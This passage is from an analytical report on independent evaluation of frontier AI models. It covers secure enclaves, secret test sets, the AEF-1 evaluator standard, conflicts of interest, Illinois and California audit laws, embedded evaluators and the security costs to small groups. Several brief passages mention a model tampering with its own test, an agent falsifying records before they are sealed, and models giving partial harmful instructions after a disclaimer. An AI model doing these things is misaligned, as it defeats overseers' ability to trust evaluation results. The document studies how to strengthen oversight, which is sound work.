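Three of these four involve Google. Enclaves normally protect a customer from a dishonest cloud company, assuming that company doesn't conspire with the chip maker. In this pilot, the cloud company was also the developer AVERI wanted to hide its prompts from. Isaac and colleagues' statement that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" therefore depends partly on Google's systems working as described. Using a rival's cloud would be more convincing, but Google would have to be willing to put Gemini's weights there.

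An enclave also doesn't prove by itself that the hidden weights belong to the model the public uses. An evaluator could send disposable prompts to both models and compare the answers, but a developer might be able to imitate the public model on ordinary questions.

Every organisation behind the technical report took part in the pilot, but the report describes the method's weaknesses fairly openly. It says that the computing overhead is below 5%, based on NVIDIA's earlier measurements, and that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck. The method will be harder to use on the most capable models, because Flash Lite ran on a single graphics chip while larger models need many machines with encrypted connections between them. It would also be poorly suited to testing agents that browse the internet, because the system is built to stop data from leaving.

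Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could stop a model from tampering with its own test, because any change to the software would alter the fingerprint and halt the run. This seems optimistic, because they explain elsewhere that the chip measures each layer of software as it loads, and that an administrator who could log in after the fingerprint was sent could change the code. An agent with similar access might be able to do the same.

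### What secrecy costs the research

AVERI's prompts are now well hidden from Google, but they are equally hidden from anyone who wants to check their quality. The same conflict between security and checking arises inside evaluation organisations, where the technology is more ordinary.

METR's silos leave fewer colleagues to check each evaluation. If each colleague who looks at an analysis independently has a 20% chance of spotting a particular mistake, the chance that at least one of them spots it is about 96% with 15 people but 36% with two. The real difference is probably smaller, because colleagues tend to overlook the same things. METR's secret copies of its code also create a risk, because a correction to the main version may never reach them.

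Confidentiality also limits what the best-informed people can say in public. If a company makes a misleading statement about an unreleased model, the METR researchers who have tested the model may have to keep quiet while people who know much less argue about the statement. METR could compare Anthropic's public and private accounts of its research speed-up only because METR had an agreement to publish a review.

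Outsiders can't replicate a secret test. ISED wants evaluators to disclose enough for others to repeat their work "where feasible", which it often isn't with private tasks. Another team can write its own questions, but if it gets a different score, nobody can easily tell whether the original evaluator made a mistake or the new questions were harder. SecureBio's policy of reporting only overall scores makes checking harder still, since a few badly written tasks could distort the average without outsiders noticing.

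MLCommons argues that a private test can earn trust if its methods are open. It plans to record who wrote each prompt, when, by what method and why it was included, and to publish its criteria for adding and retiring prompts. Critics could then object if, for example, one type of hazard had too few prompts, but they would need access to the prompts and graded answers to find an ambiguous prompt or a grading error.

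### Checking work that has to stay secret

The easiest remedy is to give one or two colleagues from outside the project access to everything, including the raw transcripts. They can catch coding errors and doubtful scoring decisions before publication, and each adds only slightly to the risk of a leak. When there are thousands of transcripts, tools can make this more practical. UK AISI has released Transect, an open-source program that helps evaluators decide which parts of an agent's work to investigate and check their interpretation against the transcript. But colleagues have the same employer as the people whose work they are checking, and often share their assumptions. If a misunderstanding about how a type of task should work were common at METR, an internal reviewer would probably share it.

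Evaluators could also seal their records with a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Any change to the file produces a different hash, and nobody can work out the contents from the hash. An evaluator could publish the hash of its analysis plan before a test and the hash of its raw results straight afterwards, without revealing either file. A reviewer who later saw the files could confirm that nobody had changed them since. This takes almost no effort, but it doesn't show whether an agent falsified a record before the evaluator sealed it. A dishonest evaluator could also seal five different plans and later reveal only the most convenient one, so evaluators should lodge their hashes with an outside body that counts them.

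Releasing the material later, as METR often does, allows much broader scrutiny. If a benchmark has a large reserve of questions, its maintainers can publish the retired ones. Critics can then look for bad questions and rerun the test on any model that is still available. But by then the developer will have made its release decision, and people may care more about a newer model. Publication also makes the questions unreliable for testing future models, which may train on them. Some biological tasks will probably never be safe to release.

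The most convincing check is a second evaluator with the same access. It can rerun the original tests, read the transcripts and try its own methods, and it has no stake in defending the first team's work. In the double-blind pilot, AVERI and the Singapore institute used different prompts and neither repeated the other's test, so their evaluations did not provide this kind of check. An enclave might make a repeat easier, since the developer would not have to give its weights to another organisation and the lawyers could reuse much of the original agreement.

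A second evaluator who checks another team's results adds to the security risk. Apollo Research has proposed a way to limit similar risks when outsiders examine a model partway through its training. As MINT Research describes the proposal, the evaluators would work on machines that the developer controls and that limit how much data can leave. A second evaluator could also work on such machines.

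There are too few qualified evaluators to repeat every evaluation, and a full repeat may take weeks that a developer doesn't want to wait. A cleared colleague and a sealed plan seem practical for any serious evaluation. A second evaluator is most useful when a mistake could change the decision, such as when a model scores just below the level at which its developer has promised stronger safeguards.

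## Shared voluntary standards for evaluators

A second evaluator can repeat the first one's work only if the developer gives it similar access and lets it publish. Evaluators mostly negotiate these terms separately, and a developer can point out that another evaluator accepted less. If evaluators agreed on a shared minimum, they could cite it in response. Readers, who usually can't see the contracts, would also know which terms an evaluator has promised not to accept.

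The main attempt so far is AEF-1, "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations". It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators that the nonprofit research lab Transluce founded and chairs. Transluce's *Governance* page describes AEF-1 as a standard and checklist and dates it to 4 December 2025. The Forum planned to release a new standard at its public launch in San Diego. The invitation, Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, listed speakers from METR, SecureBio, AVERI and the RAND Corporation, among others.

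The Forum has twelve member organisations (Bak-Coleman, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, 2026). Its chair is Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance and formerly acting director of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) calls the Forum "an industry group". That would be misleading if it suggested that AI developers run the Forum, but the members are writing rules for themselves and have an interest in rules they can already meet. They also know better than most people where negotiations with developers go wrong.

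### Five areas, and who would notice a breach

SecureBio is a member of the Forum, helped write AEF-1 and has adopted it. It explains, under five headings, how it meets the standard. The table gives a hypothetical breach for each heading.

| Area | Example of a breach | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Access and resources | Presenting a test of a weakened model as adequate | The developer and the evaluator's own staff |
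| Conflicts of interest | Hiding a fee from the developer | People who see the contract or the accounts |
| Analytic autonomy | Letting the developer rewrite a conclusion | People who see the drafts |
| Transparent methods and results | Leaving out the settings behind a score | Any careful reader |
| Sensitive information | Removing a bad result and calling it confidential | The evaluator and the developer |

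In four of the five areas, the people best placed to notice a breach work for the evaluator or the developer, and both organisations may prefer not to disclose it.

SecureBio tests a version of the model as close as possible to the one the developer will release, with the same tools, reasoning settings and safeguards. It also asks for a version without safety filters or safety training, to learn what someone who got round the safeguards could do. If the developer refuses, SecureBio can meet its rule by disclosing which versions it had and stating publicly if it believes its access was inadequate. The rule therefore doesn't oblige the developer to provide anything, and outsiders can't check what SecureBio believes about its access. A list of what the evaluator requested and what the developer refused would be easier to verify, because the developer could object to a false entry.

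Breaches of analytic autonomy usually begin with the evaluator's contract. METR disclosed that OpenAI could have blocked some of its conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol, which outsiders would not otherwise have known. An evaluator that signed the same terms and kept quiet would have looked more independent than METR did. Evaluators could remove this advantage of silence by publishing their contracts' clauses on review, redaction and withdrawal, which seem unlikely to contain trade secrets.

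Readers can enforce the rules on methods better than any of the others, because they can see when a report leaves out a setting. They can't detect a test that the evaluator ran but didn't report. SecureBio promises to disclose which tests it ran. It also plans to state which of its evaluations are private, shared with collaborators or public, which should help readers judge whether a model might have seen the questions before.

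### Ties that the conflict rules may miss

Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the AEF-1 standard makes captured evaluations look independent. In his invented example, the co-founder of an AI company hands his shares to his sister, who stays at the company, and leaves to start an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, with equity equal to what he gave up. The co-founder also worries that a harsh report would lose him future evaluations.

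Bak-Coleman finds five gaps in the rules. Possible remedies stand beside them.

| Gap that Bak-Coleman sees in AEF-1 | Possible remedy |
|---|---|
| The employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers | Disclose recent work for developers, and take anyone discussing a job off the evaluation |
| Evaluators must disclose a competitor's ownership, but nothing expressly bars a competitor's control | Bar it |
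| The rules are lenient about family, friends and colleagues | Treat close relatives' shares and jobs like the evaluator's own |
| The promise of future access can influence a current evaluation | Guarantee access in advance |
| Donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies | Ask large donors to declare them |

The first two gaps look like drafting problems that the Forum could fix in the next version. A ban on control by competitors matters because an evaluator controlled by a rival would have a reason to be too harsh, and most conflict-of-interest rules are written to prevent leniency.

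Ties between friends and colleagues are harder to deal with in such a small field. Bak-Coleman points out, for example, that Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, was previously a founding adviser to Transluce. METR and Transluce both signed agreements to assess OpenAI in November 2026. If they reach the same conclusion, readers may reasonably treat it as two opinions, but shared people and donors make those opinions somewhat less independent. Disclosing such overlaps is easy, whereas banning them might leave too few qualified evaluators.

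No disclosure rule can remove an evaluator's incentive to be lenient with a developer in the hope of being invited back. This is a good objection to relying on AEF-1 alone, but it applies to any voluntary standard for evaluators.

These ties are not enough to establish that the evaluations are clearly captured, as Bak-Coleman describes them. Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics, but a former employee may be softer on a company or much harder on it. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic while depending on it for access. Still, a good standard shouldn't require readers to guess how a tie affects an evaluator's judgement.

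### Rules that need a public report to work

SecureBio lists several practices it follows beyond the minimum set by AEF-1. These include keeping holdout sets, publishing its own report alongside the developer's, and issuing errata.

Leaving holdout sets out of a minimum standard seems reasonable, because they matter a great deal for a test with fixed questions but are of no use to an evaluator that reviews a company's documents. But a duty to publish corrections would fit easily into the standard, since any evaluator can make a mistake and publishing a correction takes little effort.

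Independent publication is the most important of the three, because many of the other protections depend on it. SecureBio's promises about wording and funding, for example, apply only to its public reports. Without a public report, a developer could describe the findings in its own words, or not mention them.

Even SecureBio's extra rule covers only results "where public disclosure is appropriate", and SecureBio plans to publish its own reports when that is necessary and helpful for transparency. This wording allows engagements that may never produce a public report, such as its current one with Anthropic.

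A better minimum would require a public statement after every completed evaluation. It could give only the developer's name, the subject, the dates, who paid and whether a fuller report will follow.

### The evaluator's own security

The practices SecureBio describes for sensitive information cover what evaluators leave out of public reports. None of them concerns API keys, staff laptops or what to do after a theft, so an evaluator could follow them all and still lose an API key as METR did in March 2026. SecureBio presents its list as key examples from AEF-1, so the full standard may include more.

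SecureBio comes closest to a security rule in its additional practices, where it reserves the right to change or decline an evaluation if protections against misuse of its testing are inadequate. It also says its procedures would withstand such misuse even if a firm broke its contract, but it doesn't explain how.

A shared standard could reasonably require evaluators to tell the developer promptly about any theft of its keys or data, and to check before a test starts that the agent can't reach outsiders. Other requirements should depend on which models and data the evaluator can access. A university group that tests public models doesn't need the controls of an organisation with unreleased models from four competing companies. If every evaluator had to meet the stricter controls, small groups might have to stop testing, but a standard that every small group could meet would reassure few developers.

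### Who says they follow it

SecureBio states that it follows AEF-1 in every model assessment. Other organisations have looser links to the standard. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) mentions that METR staff contributed to AEF-1, which is different from promising to follow it. Transluce lists AEF-1 among its governance work and has its own independence policy.

METR's later agreements show why the difference matters. In March and May 2026, Anthropic had a general veto over METR's reviews, and in June OpenAI could block certain conclusions about Sol. If AEF-1 requires the control over conclusions that SecureBio describes, METR could hardly have claimed that these reviews met it in full. Yet METR disclosed the restrictions, and the public learnt a lot from the three reports. Refusing the terms would have avoided any conflict with the standard, but it might also have left the public without the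 reports.

Evaluators could handle such cases by attaching a completed checklist to each report and explaining every exception. A general statement of adoption covers all of an organisation's work, so a reader can't tell whether a particular contract met the standard. With a checklist for each report, METR could have published the Sol results and marked the condition on autonomy as unmet. Developers would also see their names beside the exceptions, which might make the next negotiation easier.

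Nearly ten months after AEF-1 appeared, NPR reported that evaluators still had no uniform set of rules and had much less power than the companies. A standard that only evaluators sign can do little about that imbalance.

### Asking something of developers too

In September 2026, after several AI companies had called for embedding outside evaluators, the AI Evaluator Forum published its next document, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter to developers. More than 200 people have signed it. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) mentions a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of a United Nations scientific panel among the signatories of what appears to be the same letter.

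The signatories want embedded evaluators to examine serious incidents and frontier AI companies' training, deployment and safeguard practices, as well as the models. The companies should not own or govern the evaluators, or have other significant commercial business with them. Payment must not depend on the findings, and evaluators must keep full editorial control. The limit on business ties is fairly strict, but it could allow a charitable grant. For example, the OpenAI Foundation's grant for SecureBio's work on outbreaks isn't obviously commercial.

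The letter also calls on companies to embed several evaluation organisations with different expertise. So far only METR has employee-level access at Anthropic. OpenAI comes closer, with four outside assessors. The signatories want evaluators to be free to describe how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of company employees. Describing differences with employees could be valuable, since readers of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report would have judged its staff survey differently if they had known how one missing answer became a "no".

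Developers would also have to help evaluators be open about their methods, their access and the broader terms of the work. This goes beyond the practices SecureBio lists, which mostly bind the evaluator.

Bak-Coleman notes that the idea of embedding evaluators comes from nuclear safety, where inspectors are stationed at power plants. Those inspectors work for a regulator, but METR's staff work at Anthropic by invitation. If Anthropic rejected the letter's conditions, METR could complain or leave but couldn't order Anthropic to do anything.

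### The developers' versions

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) described third-party testing from the developers' side in an August technical report on how its member companies use outside assessments. According to the report, a company's internal team assesses risk in two stages, first what the model can do and then whether the company's mitigations are adequate. Outsiders can complement and support both stages by confirming the company's claims, adding methodological independence or supplying missing expertise.

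Several qualifications in the report's summary leave developers more control than the evaluators' documents do. Third-party assessments "can" take place, they may help "in appropriate contexts", and companies use them "where appropriate", which the developer would presumably decide. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter, by contrast, calls on all frontier companies to embed evaluators.

The purpose is also narrower. An outsider asked by a company to confirm a claim will naturally start with that claim, and may miss a risk the company hasn't thought of. The outsider can still be useful. In 2025, METR's follow-up questions led Anthropic to revise parts of its sabotage report, but this depended on METR being free to keep asking questions.

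The companies want evaluation science, best practice and tools to develop in parallel with longer-term standards, which the Frontier Model Forum says would make implementation of their risk frameworks more agile. There is a good case for this while methods are changing so quickly. Within about a year, METR's tasks became too easy to measure the best models, and a detailed standard for such tests might have been out of date before anyone adopted it. The case is much weaker for rules about who may veto a report, since those don't depend on how capable the models are.

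OpenAI followed with its own guidance in May 2026. It covers topics such as designing tests that reflect real use, measuring whether safeguards work and documenting results so that others can reproduce them. These topics are useful, but an evaluator could do well on all of them and still have no right to publish. The guidance also acknowledges that independent researchers often have limited access to leading models and less computing power than the companies that develop them. OpenAI is one of the few organisations that could improve this access, at least for its own models.

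### Four levels of assurance

Evaluators who meet the same minimum conditions may still deserve very different amounts of trust, because one may have spent three weeks with an API and another a year inside the company. AVERI has proposed a scale for this. Miles Brundage, its co-founder and OpenAI's former policy chief, announced the work when the institute launched. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. It requires deep and secure access to non-public information, so the auditor's security is part of the definition.

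The scale has four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* charts them from limited to very high assurance, with more access and a more comprehensive assessment at each step. At AAL-1, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time. At AAL-4, they check the company continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them.

The possibility of deception changes what auditors need. METR's test of Sol probably belongs near the bottom of the scale, because it was short and METR had to take OpenAI's questionnaire answers largely on trust. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI's first selection of transcripts left out most of the relevant activity, apparently by accident. An auditor at the top level would need to detect deliberate omissions, probably by taking records directly from the company's systems.

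Moving up the scale should therefore improve the evidence, but the deeper access also increases the risks of theft and dependence. An auditor at the higher levels would need stronger security and stricter conflict-of-interest rules than AEF-1's minimum, and some guarantee that the company can't end the audit because it dislikes the findings.

The levels could also confuse people who see only the number. A high level means the auditor has good grounds for its conclusion, which may be that the company's safeguards are poor. The auditor also needs something definite to check. If a developer claims only that the risk from its model is "very low", years of access may not settle the claim, because the auditor and the developer could agree on all the facts and still disagree about what counts as low.

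## What could make these practices spread

SecureBio follows AEF-1 voluntarily. Other evaluators would be more likely to adopt such practices if ignoring them meant losing access, money or the right to do the work. Developers, funders, certifiers, operators of shared facilities and lawmakers can each impose such a penalty, but they don't all care about the same practices.

### Developers' contracts and funders' conditions

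A developer can make security a condition of access to its models. Its contract might require approved laptops, keys that expire after a day and a report of any theft within 24 hours. The developer can enforce these terms within minutes by cutting off access, without going to court. Such terms are probably the quickest way to improve evaluators' security, since anyone who tests an unreleased model has to sign an agreement anyway.

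Contracts are much worse at spreading research integrity than information security. A developer loses if an evaluator leaks its secrets, but it may gain if the evaluator softens a finding, so it has little reason to insist on the evaluator's right to publish. The developer could also set security demands that an unwelcome critic can't meet, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether those demands were reasonable.

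Kalkar and colleagues suggest a way to settle such disputes. Before testing, the evaluator would write down its question, its methods and the evidence it needs, and an oversight body would check that the request was proportionate. A company that objected would have to propose an alternative, and an independent arbitrator would make a binding decision. The EU's Digital Services Act already has similar rules for researchers who want data from online platforms.

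Kalkar and colleagues would also let an evaluator report "insufficient evidence" as a proper finding, so that a company couldn't pass an evaluation by withholding information. Evaluators could adopt this rule now, without waiting for an arbitrator.

A funder can attach conditions to a grant, such as a completed AEF-1 checklist with every report, and withhold the next payment from a group that ignores them. This gives funders influence over university groups that test only public models and never sign a contract with a developer. But they have no such influence over an evaluator that is funded by fees, and few funders could tell whether a group's security works.

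Grants also end. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently*, examined 12 evaluation projects concerning African languages, institutions or users, and found that all 12 relied on temporary resources. They argue that project funding can pay for a good evaluation but is poorly suited to sustaining an institution that keeps testing as models change. Security has the same problem, because a group still has to update its laptops and answer alerts after the grant runs out. A funder that wants a group to match METR's level of security should pay for that security over several years, separately from any particular study.

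### Certification

Certification would let developers and readers rely on someone else's check of an evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues want an oversight body to approve organisations for particular kinds of work, so approval to assess AI tutors wouldn't cover assessing hacking skills. The body would inspect a random sample of finished evaluations, along with the most consequential ones and any that drew credible complaints. An evaluator that published an unsupported conclusion would have to redo the work at its own expense. After serious or repeated failures, it would get no new assignments and could lose its approval. Approved evaluators couldn't sell companies advice on fixing the problems they found.

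A separate body would certify individual evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues propose borrowing proficiency tests from forensic science and, where feasible, hiding them among an evaluator's ordinary work. For example, someone could train a model with a known flaw and see whether the evaluator found it. Such a test would reveal more about an evaluator's competence than a SOC 2 report, which covers the evaluator's controls. Proficiency tests would work less well for judgements that have no known answer, such as whether a risk is "very low".

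Even a competent evaluator can use a method that doesn't support its conclusion. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want research institutions to test the methods too, and evaluators to disclose when no reliable method exists. They would start by checking only expertise and quality control, then add requirements as the science improves. This seems wise, because advances in models could soon make today's tests obsolete, along with any certificate tied to them.

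Certification is a long way off because, as Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge, neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet. Even once they exist, an evaluator could decline to get certified unless a developer, funder or law requires it.

### Shared secure facilities

A small group could avoid much of the cost of security by working in a facility that someone else protects. The facility would hold the model or the confidential documents and use technical limits to stop visitors from copying them. Its operator could enforce many rules automatically. For example, a researcher who never receives an access key can't leave it on a personal server.

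However, whoever runs the facility gains power over the evaluation. Adan and colleagues distinguish design authority (control over what to test and how to score it) from infrastructure authority (control over the computers, data, money and model access). They looked for both in three joint tests that an international network of government institutes ran in 2024 and 2025, and in each test the institutes that led the work also ran the models.

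Kenya's institute is the clearest example of designing tests without the infrastructure to run them. In a 2025 test of AI agents, it created new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but there is no record that it ran a model itself. According to the published reports, Kenya's tasks were run by the lead institute, which also supplied the scoring tools. Automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff had translated and annotated the Kiswahili material, so they were well placed to notice scoring errors, but they had little control over the tools that made those errors.

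Money doesn't fully explain this division of labour. Canada also has no documented model runs in any of the exercises, while Australia ran its own tests in two of them. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that Kenya and Canada may have chosen narrower roles, or that the reports may have described the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's.

A shared facility could avoid repeating the pattern by letting each group run models directly, publish separately and keep using the tests it helped to build. It would also need to isolate each group's work, or a single break-in could expose several evaluators' projects.

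### What the laws require

Laws can impose duties on developers, on evaluators or on both. Illinois has mostly chosen developers and California mostly evaluators.

Illinois, California and New York are the three US states with major laws on frontier AI, and only Illinois requires an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Some of the law's other rules, such as those on reporting safety incidents, also apply to smaller developers. The law takes effect in January 2027 and the audits start in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

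The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires each developer above the revenue threshold to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the act's requirements, which include following its own published safety framework. The auditor doesn't have to test a model, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

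The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. This rule is in the section that the auditor must check, so a thorough audit would compare the developer's public claims with its private evidence, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. This comparison could be the most valuable part of the audit, if auditors interpret their job that broadly.

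The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The act bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, and it bans payment that depends on the result. But it doesn't define "financial interest", and it requires the auditor only to disclose its staff's conflicts of interest, not to remove those people from the audit. An employee who owned the developer's shares might therefore be able to take part. The auditor must also have experience employing or contracting with experts on frontier model safety, but an accounting firm could meet this requirement by hiring consultants.

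The auditor has a right to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may restrict note-taking and copying, and may require confidentiality and on-site review. These restrictions protect secrets, but an auditor with few notes would find it hard to prove later what it had seen. The act sets no minimum security standard for auditors, so careless practices would be illegal only if they broke the developer's rules or another law.

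Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and describe what kind of material it removed and why. The developer can't suppress an unfavourable report unnoticed, because everyone knows that one is due each year. But the act doesn't require anyone independent to check the redactions, and state officials can apparently demand only the redacted version.

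The act sets penalties for developers but none for auditors. A state agency can charge a developer $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement, a separate yearly filing about its ownership and contacts. If a developer skips the audit or misleads the public about risk, only the state attorney general can seek a penalty. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For any company large enough to need an audit, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. A developer might find the penalty cheaper than publishing a damaging report, although openly breaking the law would also hurt its reputation.

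California's SB 813 (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) creates an official status for evaluators. By January 2028, a state agency must write the criteria for becoming an "independent verification organization" and procedures for suspending one. The agency must consider an applicant's technical expertise, conflicts of interest and freedom from control by the company being assessed. Evaluators may accept reasonable market rates, but payment can't depend on the result. The suspension procedures must take account of "lapses in cybersecurity", which gives evaluators a direct legal reason to protect the information they hold.

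No developer has to hire one of these organisations, though. The main incentive is that a court may consider an audit under the law's standards when someone sues over harm from an AI system. An earlier version of the bill, described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, went further and would have set up a dedicated commission and covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard".

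California's AB 1405 adds a public register of AI auditors. According to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. Auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, or audit a company if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Anyone can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register. If AB 1405 defines covered audits as SB 813 does, they concern compliance with state law, so a university group that only publishes a benchmark wouldn't have to register.

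| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's duty | Hire an auditor every year and publish a redacted report | None to hire an evaluator | None in the summary |
| Evaluator's independence | No financial interest in the developer, no payment by result | No payment by result, no operational dependence on the assessed company | No job-seeking during an audit, no ties that impair independence |
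| Evaluator's competence | Experience of working with frontier safety experts | Criteria due by 2028 | Must give the state specified information |
| Evaluator's security | Whatever the developer imposes | Lapses count towards suspension | Not in the summary |
| Who can be punished | The developer | The evaluator, through loss of status | The auditor |

In the EU, developers that sign the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) promise to let qualified outsiders evaluate models that pose systemic risks. To qualify, evaluators need relevant expertise, suitable security and an agreement to protect confidential information. A developer that searches early but finds no qualified evaluator can go ahead without one, so a shortage of qualified evaluators weakens the promise.

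Illinois's duty to hire and California's power to suspend would work better together, for example if Illinois accepted only auditors with California's designation. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would combine the two approaches nationally. Kalkar and colleagues report that it would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by an organisation licensed through the Department of Commerce.

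Kalkar and colleagues object that these measures concentrate on catastrophes and on the companies that build the models. An employer that screens job applicants with AI needs evidence about its own use of the system, which a test of the underlying model may not provide. This is a fair criticism of a general system of AI oversight but a weaker reason to change the Illinois audit, since other laws could cover hiring and few organisations have the skills to investigate a loss of control.

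### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators with "employee-like" privileges and to give them access to models before release. Kalkar and colleagues attribute the promises to growing public and political pressure. Anthropic soon announced a partnership with Accenture to build an evaluation practice. In October, Anthropic gave METR's six employees laptops and desks. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors.

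Both companies acted within about two months, but their promises leave them a lot of discretion. Anthropic committed to "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks", which Kalkar and colleagues call vague, and no outside body can decide how much is enough. The dispute over what reviewers may publish also began almost immediately.

Working inside a company gives evaluators better evidence. They can ask the engineer who ran an experiment what went wrong, or find a document that nobody thought to send them. An embedded team might have noticed sooner that OpenAI's first selection of transcripts from the Hugging Face attack was incomplete.

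Embedding evaluators at a developer also brings them closer to the people they are judging. Kalkar and colleagues note that qualified evaluators already share friends, professional networks and ideas about risk with developers' staff. After a year of working alongside those staff, an evaluator may find it harder to write that a colleague's safety work is inadequate, even if nobody applies any pressure. One safeguard would be to have the embedded team gather the evidence and people outside the company write the conclusion, but the outsiders would then need access to the same secrets.

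If embedded evaluators leave the evidence on the developer's computers, someone who breaks into METR will find less to steal. The developer can also install updates, monitor logins and revoke access. But its administrators might be able to see which files the evaluators open and what they write in their drafts. The evaluators therefore need somewhere private to write, and the developer should agree not to monitor their work except to investigate a suspected breach.

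The developer also controls the evaluators' records. If it ended the arrangement after a disagreement, the evaluators could lose their laptops and the evidence for their conclusions. An outside body could hold an encrypted copy of the records that neither side could open alone. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it also has to stop one company's secrets from reaching the other. A separate team for each company would be sensible.

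Under California's SB 813, an approved evaluator should have no operational dependence on the company it assesses. It isn't clear whether people who rely on that company's laptops, offices and internal tools would qualify. A strict reading could exclude the evaluators with the best access, so the agency should probably focus on whether the company can influence their conclusions.

### What METR's measures would cost a group of five

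METR can afford security specialists, but a professor with four researchers probably can't. METR's package of measures seems to have no public price, so the table estimates the burden in working days. The figures are rough guesses for a group with ordinary university IT support and a member who can run a server.

| Measure | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Security keys, approved laptops and automatic updates | 10 days | 5 days |
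| A private network and a proxy that checks each request | 40 | 20 |
| Central logs, and answering alerts | 20 | 30 |
| Regular access reviews | 5 | 8 |
| Confidentiality levels, codenames, training and a log of slips | 15 | 15 |
| An outside security test and a SOC 2 examination | 30 | 20 |
| **Total** | **120** | **98** |

Five people together work about 1,100 days a year, so the group would lose roughly 11% of its time in the first year and 9% after that, or about half of one person's job. It would also have to pay for equipment, the security test and the accountant.

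The hardest part, which averages don't show, is that somebody has to respond to alerts at night and during holidays. In a group of five, each member would be on call about ten weeks a year. If the group instead copied METR's plan for a security lead and a full-time security engineer, it would grow from five people to seven and its salary bill would rise by around 40%.

Registration could add to the cost. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) gives the state's estimate that running an earlier version of the auditor scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees had to cover the lower figure and a hypothetical 100 auditors registered, each would pay $50,000 a year. Taxpayers may cover part of the cost, but a flat fee close to that size would still matter far more to a small group than to Accenture.

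Evaluations can be cheap to run. Adan and colleagues describe a speech recognition study by Sunbird AI, in Uganda, that used about 20 hours of computing on high-end graphics chips. A South African team tested language models on university hardware and some commercial cloud services, without external funding. METR's full set of measures could cost groups like these more than their research, and would protect developers' secrets, which these groups don't hold.

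### Would high requirements exclude small groups?

If every evaluator had to meet METR's standards, evaluation might be left to METR, a few government institutes and some large consultancies. Adan and colleagues point out that the organisations that drafted minimum standards such as AEF-1 mostly had the resources to meet them already. They compared eight African evaluations with AEF-1, and none documented all its conditions. They add that few academic evaluations anywhere would document them all, which suggests that a strict universal minimum would exclude much academic work.

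This would be unfair, and it would also make the evidence worse. In a joint test across several languages, the work on Kiswahili showed that models sometimes added a disclaimer but still gave partial harmful instructions. A team without Kiswahili speakers could easily have missed this. Kalkar and colleagues also worry that a small pool of like-minded evaluators will overlook the same things.

Adan and colleagues argue that access alone doesn't make an evaluator independent. Among their 12 cases, African teams that controlled the design but not the infrastructure achieved partial independence at most, while the two teams with control of both achieved a high level.

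This result is less striking than it sounds because, as Adan and colleagues acknowledge, their definition of independence includes the ability to run and repeat tests, so the link is partly built in. They also count a charity's grant as money the evaluator controls while it lasts, but a company's free credits as only partly under the evaluator's control. Their "independence" doesn't always mean independence from the developer, since one of their cases, Lelapa AI in South Africa, benchmarked a model it had trained itself. The practical point still holds, because a group that depends on short-term credits can't promise to test the next model.

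There is a good argument on the other side, which is that each additional evaluator with sensitive access gives attackers another way in. Suppose every evaluator has a 2% chance of a serious breach each year. With one evaluator the annual risk is 2%, but with ten it is

1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup> ≈ 18%

This assumes that breaches are independent and that all ten hold equally sensitive access. A developer would have good reason to refuse the tenth evaluator unless its security was excellent. The argument is much weaker for public models, since a thief can already buy access to them.

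### Matching the requirements to the access

Security requirements should therefore depend mainly on what an evaluator can reach. A possible scheme would have three levels:

| The evaluator can reach | Security it needs |
|---|---|
| Public models | Keys with spending limits, and prompt reporting of theft |
| Unreleased models, or models without safeguards | All of the above, plus approved devices, short-lived keys and separation between projects |
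| Internal documents, or a model's internal workings | All of the above, plus work only on the developer's or a shared facility's machines, and regular outside security tests |

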